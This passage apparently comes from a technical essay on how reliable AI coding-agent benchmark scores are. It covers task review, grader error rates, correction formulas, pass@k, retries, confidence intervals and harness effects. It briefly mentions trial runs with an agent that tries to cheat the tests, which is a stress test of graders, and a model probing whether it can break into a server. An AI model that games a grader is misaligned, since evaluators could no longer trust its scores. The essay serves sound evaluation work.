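The 195 submissions covered only 39 tasks, five per task. A bad test can affect every submission for its task, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of submissions. If six of the 110 tasks had bad tests, a random sample of 39 tasks would miss all six about 7% of the time. The review makes widespread errors unlikely, but a few bad tests could remain.

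La and colleagues had also revised the tests after trial runs with the same 11 systems. They then froze the tests and had every system attempt all the tasks again, so they didn't score any submission they had used to correct the tests.

### How Terminal-Bench reviews its tasks

Terminal-Bench asks contributors to get a task idea approved before building it. The finished task then goes through automated checks, a review by an AI agent, trial runs, and reviews by people, including a senior reviewer. The trial runs include the reference solution, leading models, and an agent that tries to cheat. Experts in each task's field also check that the instruction matches the tests.

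Other benchmarks with demanding reviews reject many candidate tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026) accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the expert review included checking that each task description covered everything the grader would inspect. Only 45% of the candidate tasks passed.

Tasks can still need repairs after this much review. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks when it came out in July 2026. Version 4.0, which followed in August according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The current instructions for running Terminal-Bench use version 4.1.0. Under the benchmark's numbering rule, an update from 4.0 to 4.1 requires only regrading.

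AI agents can help find defects, but people still need to make the final decisions, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The agents that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench 2.0 found 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired (71.4%). Only 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired, which implies about 15 false alarms. Both rates may be too high because the agents' reports helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

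The repairs raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points and moved some agents by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed similar. On five tasks, pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mostly because the old checks had rejected correct work.

### Before releasing a score

An evaluator can use this list before publishing results:

- The reference solution passes repeatedly in a new workspace, with time and memory to spare.
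- The score of an agent that does nothing is ready to publish alongside the others.
- Several different correct solutions pass, including one by someone who saw only the instruction.
- The grader rejects every planted fault, or there is a written explanation for each one that passes.
- Regrading the saved results gives the same verdicts.
- People have reviewed random samples of passes and fails from many different tasks.
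- The test has a version number, and users can see what changed since the last version.

If a task fails one of these checks, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep it:

- Repair the task if its purpose is clear and the corrected version passes the procedure.
- Exclude it if nobody can make it valid with reasonable effort, which is also the rule in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks. Leave a faulty task out of every model's score until someone repairs it.
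- Retire a sound task once it no longer measures what it should, for instance because its solution is public or every current model solves it. Terminal-Bench considers a task saturated when all the latest models it compares, including the smaller ones, solve it five times out of five.

Repairing a faulty task is usually better than excluding it, even though it takes more work. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 19 were rated hard and only two easy. Dropping all 28 would have made the benchmark easier and removed many of the tasks that best separate strong agents.

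## Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is the share of runs that pass. But even a well-tested grader makes mistakes, and agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which tasks the evaluator included and which harness the agent ran in. An evaluator can estimate how much each of these affects the score.

### From the pass rate to the true success rate

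Suppose an agent really does the task in a share t of its runs. The grader passes a share a of the wrong work and fails a share b of the correct work. The observed pass rate is then

q = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

The first term counts correct work that passes, and the second counts wrong work that passes. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.50, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.65.

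This grader shrinks the 20-point gap between the two agents to 15 points, because it multiplies every gap by 1 − a − b, or 0.75. An agent that always succeeds scores 80% and one that always fails scores 5%, so the grader underrates strong agents and slightly overrates weak ones. The two kinds of error cancel out only for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

Solving for t gives the correction:

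t = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the first agent, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60. The guessing correction for multiple choice is the same formula with b = 0 and a = 1/k.

If all agents face the same error rates, the grader compresses the scores but keeps the order. Error rates can differ, though. An over-strict test, for instance, rejects less correct work from an agent that remembers the original fix. In this invented case, that reverses the ranking:

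| | True success rate | Wrong work passed (a) | Correct work failed (b) | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 5% | 25% | 54% |
| Agent B | 65% | 5% | 10% | 60% |

Correcting both scores with the average error rates would leave B ahead. The evaluator has to estimate the rates for each agent separately.

### Three ways to state the same errors

Error rates are easy to misread because people divide the same errors by different totals. Suppose the first agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. The grader passes 500 of them:

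| | Number | Share of all verdicts | Share of the correct or wrong work | Share of the passes or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 20 | 2% | 5% of the wrong work | 4% of the passes |
| False negatives | 120 | 12% | 20% of the correct work | 24% of the fails |

Only the 5% and the 20% belong in the formula above. An evaluator who has people review random samples of passes and fails gets the figures in the last column instead, which give the true rate directly. Since 96% of the passes and 24% of the fails were correct, t = 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.60.

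### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, when it launched its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each change solved the problem. The audit found 8.5% false positives and 24% false negatives on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE.

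VentureBeat's figures for the graders' errors, 8.5% for accepting wrong implementations and 24% for rejecting correct ones, are almost certainly shares of all verdicts. They add up to 32.5%, which matches the article's statement that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. The article's wording suggests conditional rates, meaning that the graders accepted 8.5% of wrong implementations and rejected 24% of correct ones. In that case, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%. The figures could still be conditional rates if the article's total came from mistakenly adding them.

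The correction for shares of all verdicts is simple: subtract the false positives from the pass rate and add the false negatives. The result can be very different from the one for conditional rates:

| Pass rate in the reviewed runs | True rate if the figures are shares of all verdicts | True rate if they are conditional rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| 70% | 85.5% | 91.1% |

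Shares of all verdicts apply only to the runs that Datacurve reviewed. To correct another agent's score, an evaluator would first have to convert the shares to conditional rates. If half of the reviewed runs passed, the grader accepted about 25% of the wrong work and rejected about 37% of the correct work, both much higher than the headline figures.

Those rates can't hold for every agent. On either reading, the grader rejected at least 24% of correct work, so even a perfect agent would score at most 76%, but the best pass rate on the public tasks later reached 80.3%. Newer agents may match the tests' hidden details more often, or the audit may have overestimated the false negatives. The audit used a language model as its judge and a small sample of 30 tasks. If the 30 runs on each task all had the same kind of result, the 24% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. OpenAI's figure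 of about 30% doesn't confirm the 24%, because it counts broken tasks rather than wrong verdicts.

### How reliable DeepSWE is

DeepSWE addresses several of SWE-Bench Pro's weaknesses. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes 113 original tasks in five programming languages, with hidden tests that accept any code that behaves correctly, whatever names it uses internally. Datacurve also published the tasks, trajectories and grading software, so others can check its claims.

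Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each task's reference solution through that task's grader. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software component. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a flaky test or a change in outside software. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's 1.1% figure doesn't rule out a larger problem.

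In June, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) moved grading to a clean container, removed flaky tests and fixed problems with changed software packages. Scores changed by less than four points for most of the ten configurations that ran on both versions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, so a DeepSWE score needs to be reported with its version number.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

If an agent has a probability p of passing a task, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

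- the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k
- the chance of passing every time is pᵏ, often written pass^k

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator must calculate these for each task and then average them. The overall pass rate isn't enough because it doesn't show how the passes are spread across tasks. For example, two hypothetical agents could both pass 50% of their runs. The first has a 50% chance of passing each task, while the second passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

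| | At least one pass in 3 | All 3 pass | At least one pass in 5 | All 5 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 87.5% | 12.5% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Mostly passes half, mostly fails half | 63.5% | 36.5% | 70.5% | 29.5% |

The first agent looks better if one success is enough, and the second looks better if every attempt has to succeed. A hotel would care more about whether every attempt succeeds, since every guest expects a correct booking. A developer testing whether a model can break into a server would care more about whether any attempt succeeds, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

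Real failures cluster by task too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The models passed 76.1% of the tasks on average, and 84.4% of the tasks had at least one pass. If the models' failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 98.6%. All three models failed the other 15.6%, perhaps partly because some tests were too strict.

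Someone with three attempts also has to choose one, and pass@3 is the score they would get if they always chose a passing attempt when there was one. When a language model chose among the three without seeing the hidden tests, the score was 78.2%, only 1.4 points above the best single model.

### Retrying until the tests pass

A program can choose automatically by rerunning the agent until its work passes some tests. This works well if the tests never accept wrong work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that it has a hard limit if they sometimes do, because more attempts don't make a pass any more trustworthy. The share of passes that are correct is

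t(1 − b) / [t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a]

and the number of attempts doesn't appear in it.

With the earlier error rates, 96% of passes are correct on a task that the agent gets right 60% of the time. On a hard task that it gets right only 5% of the time, fewer than half are. Retrying on the hard task would have these results:

| Attempts allowed | No pass | Accepts correct work | Accepts wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
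| 1 | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 50 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The agent passes most of a benchmark's easy tasks in the first few attempts. Later passes come mainly from hard tasks, and a larger share of those passes are false positives. False negatives do less harm because the agent can try again, unless the tests reject every correct solution.

The table assumes that each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. In practice, a test with a gap may accept the same mistake every time, while a thorough test rejects almost every wrong attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the problem.

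The experiments used two sets of short Python problems. Models retried each problem until their code passed the original tests, and larger hidden test sets then checked the accepted code. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Weaker models submit more wrong work, so a larger share of their passes would be false positives even if the tests accepted wrong work at the same rate for every model. The result therefore doesn't show that a differs between models, though Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile code that happens to pass the tests.

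The researchers also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. For a weak model and a high penalty, it could be zero. The argument still applies to today's agents, though the exact numbers don't, because the models are now old and the problems were small. *ROC-n-reroll* extends the argument mathematically, showing that the accuracy of such methods on a given problem depends on how the verifier trades off accepting correct work against accepting wrong work.

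### Error bars for 100 tasks

An agent that passes 50 of 100 tasks scores 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 40% to 60%.

Correcting for grader errors widens the interval. Dividing by 0.75 increases the margin from 9.8 to 13.1 points, so the corrected score of 60% has an interval from 47% to 73%. This interval is still too narrow if the error rates are estimates.

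Running each task five times gives 500 verdicts but still only 100 tasks. If one task happens to suit the agent, all five of its runs are likely to pass, so they don't provide five separate pieces of evidence about other tasks. For n tasks with r runs each, the variance of the score is

[variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / r] / n

where p is the agent's chance of passing a given task. More runs shrink only the second term. For the agent that passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the margins are:

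| Runs per task | Calculation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 independent tasks | ±9.8 points |
| 5 | Runs grouped by task | ±8.3 points |
| 5 | All 500 runs treated as independent (wrong) | ±4.4 points |
| Unlimited | Runs grouped by task | ±7.8 points |

The grouped margins describe how well the score predicts results on similar tasks. A much narrower interval can be correct for describing how much the score would change in another run of the same 100 tasks. With five runs per task, that margin is 2.6 points for this agent. Readers need to know which interval they are looking at.

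A score's margin of error depends on whether repeated runs of the same task are treated as independent results. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, the DeepSWE benchmark's launch page, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 70% ± 4%. That margin matches a calculation that treats four runs of 113 tasks as 452 independent results. If all four runs of a task always had the same result, the margin would be about 8 points. The right margin for predicting results on new tasks lies between the two. Version 1.1 of the benchmark gives Kimi K2.7 Code 31% ± 1%. With only 113 tasks, a margin that small can describe only how stable the score is on those tasks.

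When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can give a more precise estimate of the gap between them. Suppose A passes 60 of 100 tasks and B passes 50. If A alone passed 15 tasks and B alone passed 5, the 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. If A alone passed 30 and B alone passed 20, the margin is about 13.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Readers need the results for each task to distinguish these cases, because the totals are the same.

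### The same model in different harnesses

A confidence interval applies only to the harness the evaluator used. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran the same models on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, a general-purpose one and SWE-Agent, which was built for repository work.

| Model | General-purpose harness | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 46% |
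| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 6% | 54% |

Opus 4.1 led o4-mini by 36 points in one harness and tied with it in the other. On a set of web tasks, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42% to 37% in the SeeAct harness but lost by 32% to 40% in Browser-Use. Most of these results come from single runs. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points, so Opus 4.1's 12-point gain is uncertain, but GPT-5's 34-point gain is too large to be noise.

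*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and programming tasks, once each. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 completed in full ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. If all seven harnesses were equally good, chance alone would separate the best and worst by up to about 7 points on average. The 13.5-point gap therefore probably includes a real difference between harnesses, but one smaller than 13.5 points.

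The order of the models also depended on the harness here. GLM-5.3 completed more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code (27.7% to 23.0%) but fewer in OpenClaw (26.6% to 31.0%). Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better in that harness.

The biggest difference arose because Qwen3.8-27B tried to use a file-reading tool in Goose that only OpenCode provides. With partial credit, the model averaged 65.1% in OpenCode and 25.9% in Goose. In a sample of its Goose runs, 68 of its 69 calls to nonexistent tools were attempts to use that file-reading tool. Other models read the files through Goose's command line. Qwen's low score in Goose is therefore weak evidence of how well it does the same work with familiar tools.

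For most models, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was smaller, at 5.0 to 9.5 points. Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on others. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by only about 2.6 points compared with using one harness for all models. Part of the apparent advantage of a model's best harness therefore disappears on new tasks.

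Using one harness for every model is simpler, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Datacurve uses mini-swe-agent for all DeepSWE scores and reported that it matched or beat the companies' own harnesses. Kim notes that this comparison used only ten tasks, with one run per combination of model and harness. With ten tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

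### What a published score should state

Epoch AI's page on DeepSWE names the harness and the reasoning effort, and explains that each configuration attempts every task four times. It also says that timeouts count as failures, while infrastructure errors don't count at all. These details let a reader work out what the percentage means. A full report would state:

- **The benchmark:** its version, the number of tasks, and any tasks or runs left out. On *DeepSWE v1.1*, for example, 73 of Claude Fable 5's 2,260 runs are missing because a US government directive suspended access to the model.
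- **The model:** its exact version, reasoning effort, provider and test dates. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name.
- **The harness and limits:** the harness version and the limits on time, steps, memory and network access, along with the average cost per task.
- **The scoring rule:** the number of attempts, whether one success is enough, and whether the score includes partial credit.
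- **The interval:** whether it covers new tasks or only reruns of the same ones.
- **The grader's errors:** how many passes and fails people reviewed, how many were wrong, and what an agent that does nothing scores.
- **The results for each task:** these let others compare agents task by task and recalculate scores if a task turns out to be faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers them for 68 configurations.

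The hotel agent's result might read: "The agent passed 50% of its runs on version 1.2 of the test, with five runs on each of 100 tasks (the 95% interval for similar tasks is 42% to 58%). It passed 30% of the tasks all five times. Reviewers checked 100 passes and 100 fails and found 4 wrong passes and 24 wrong fails, which suggests a true success rate of about 60%. An agent that did nothing passed 3%." The model, harness, limits and a link to the full results would go beside it.
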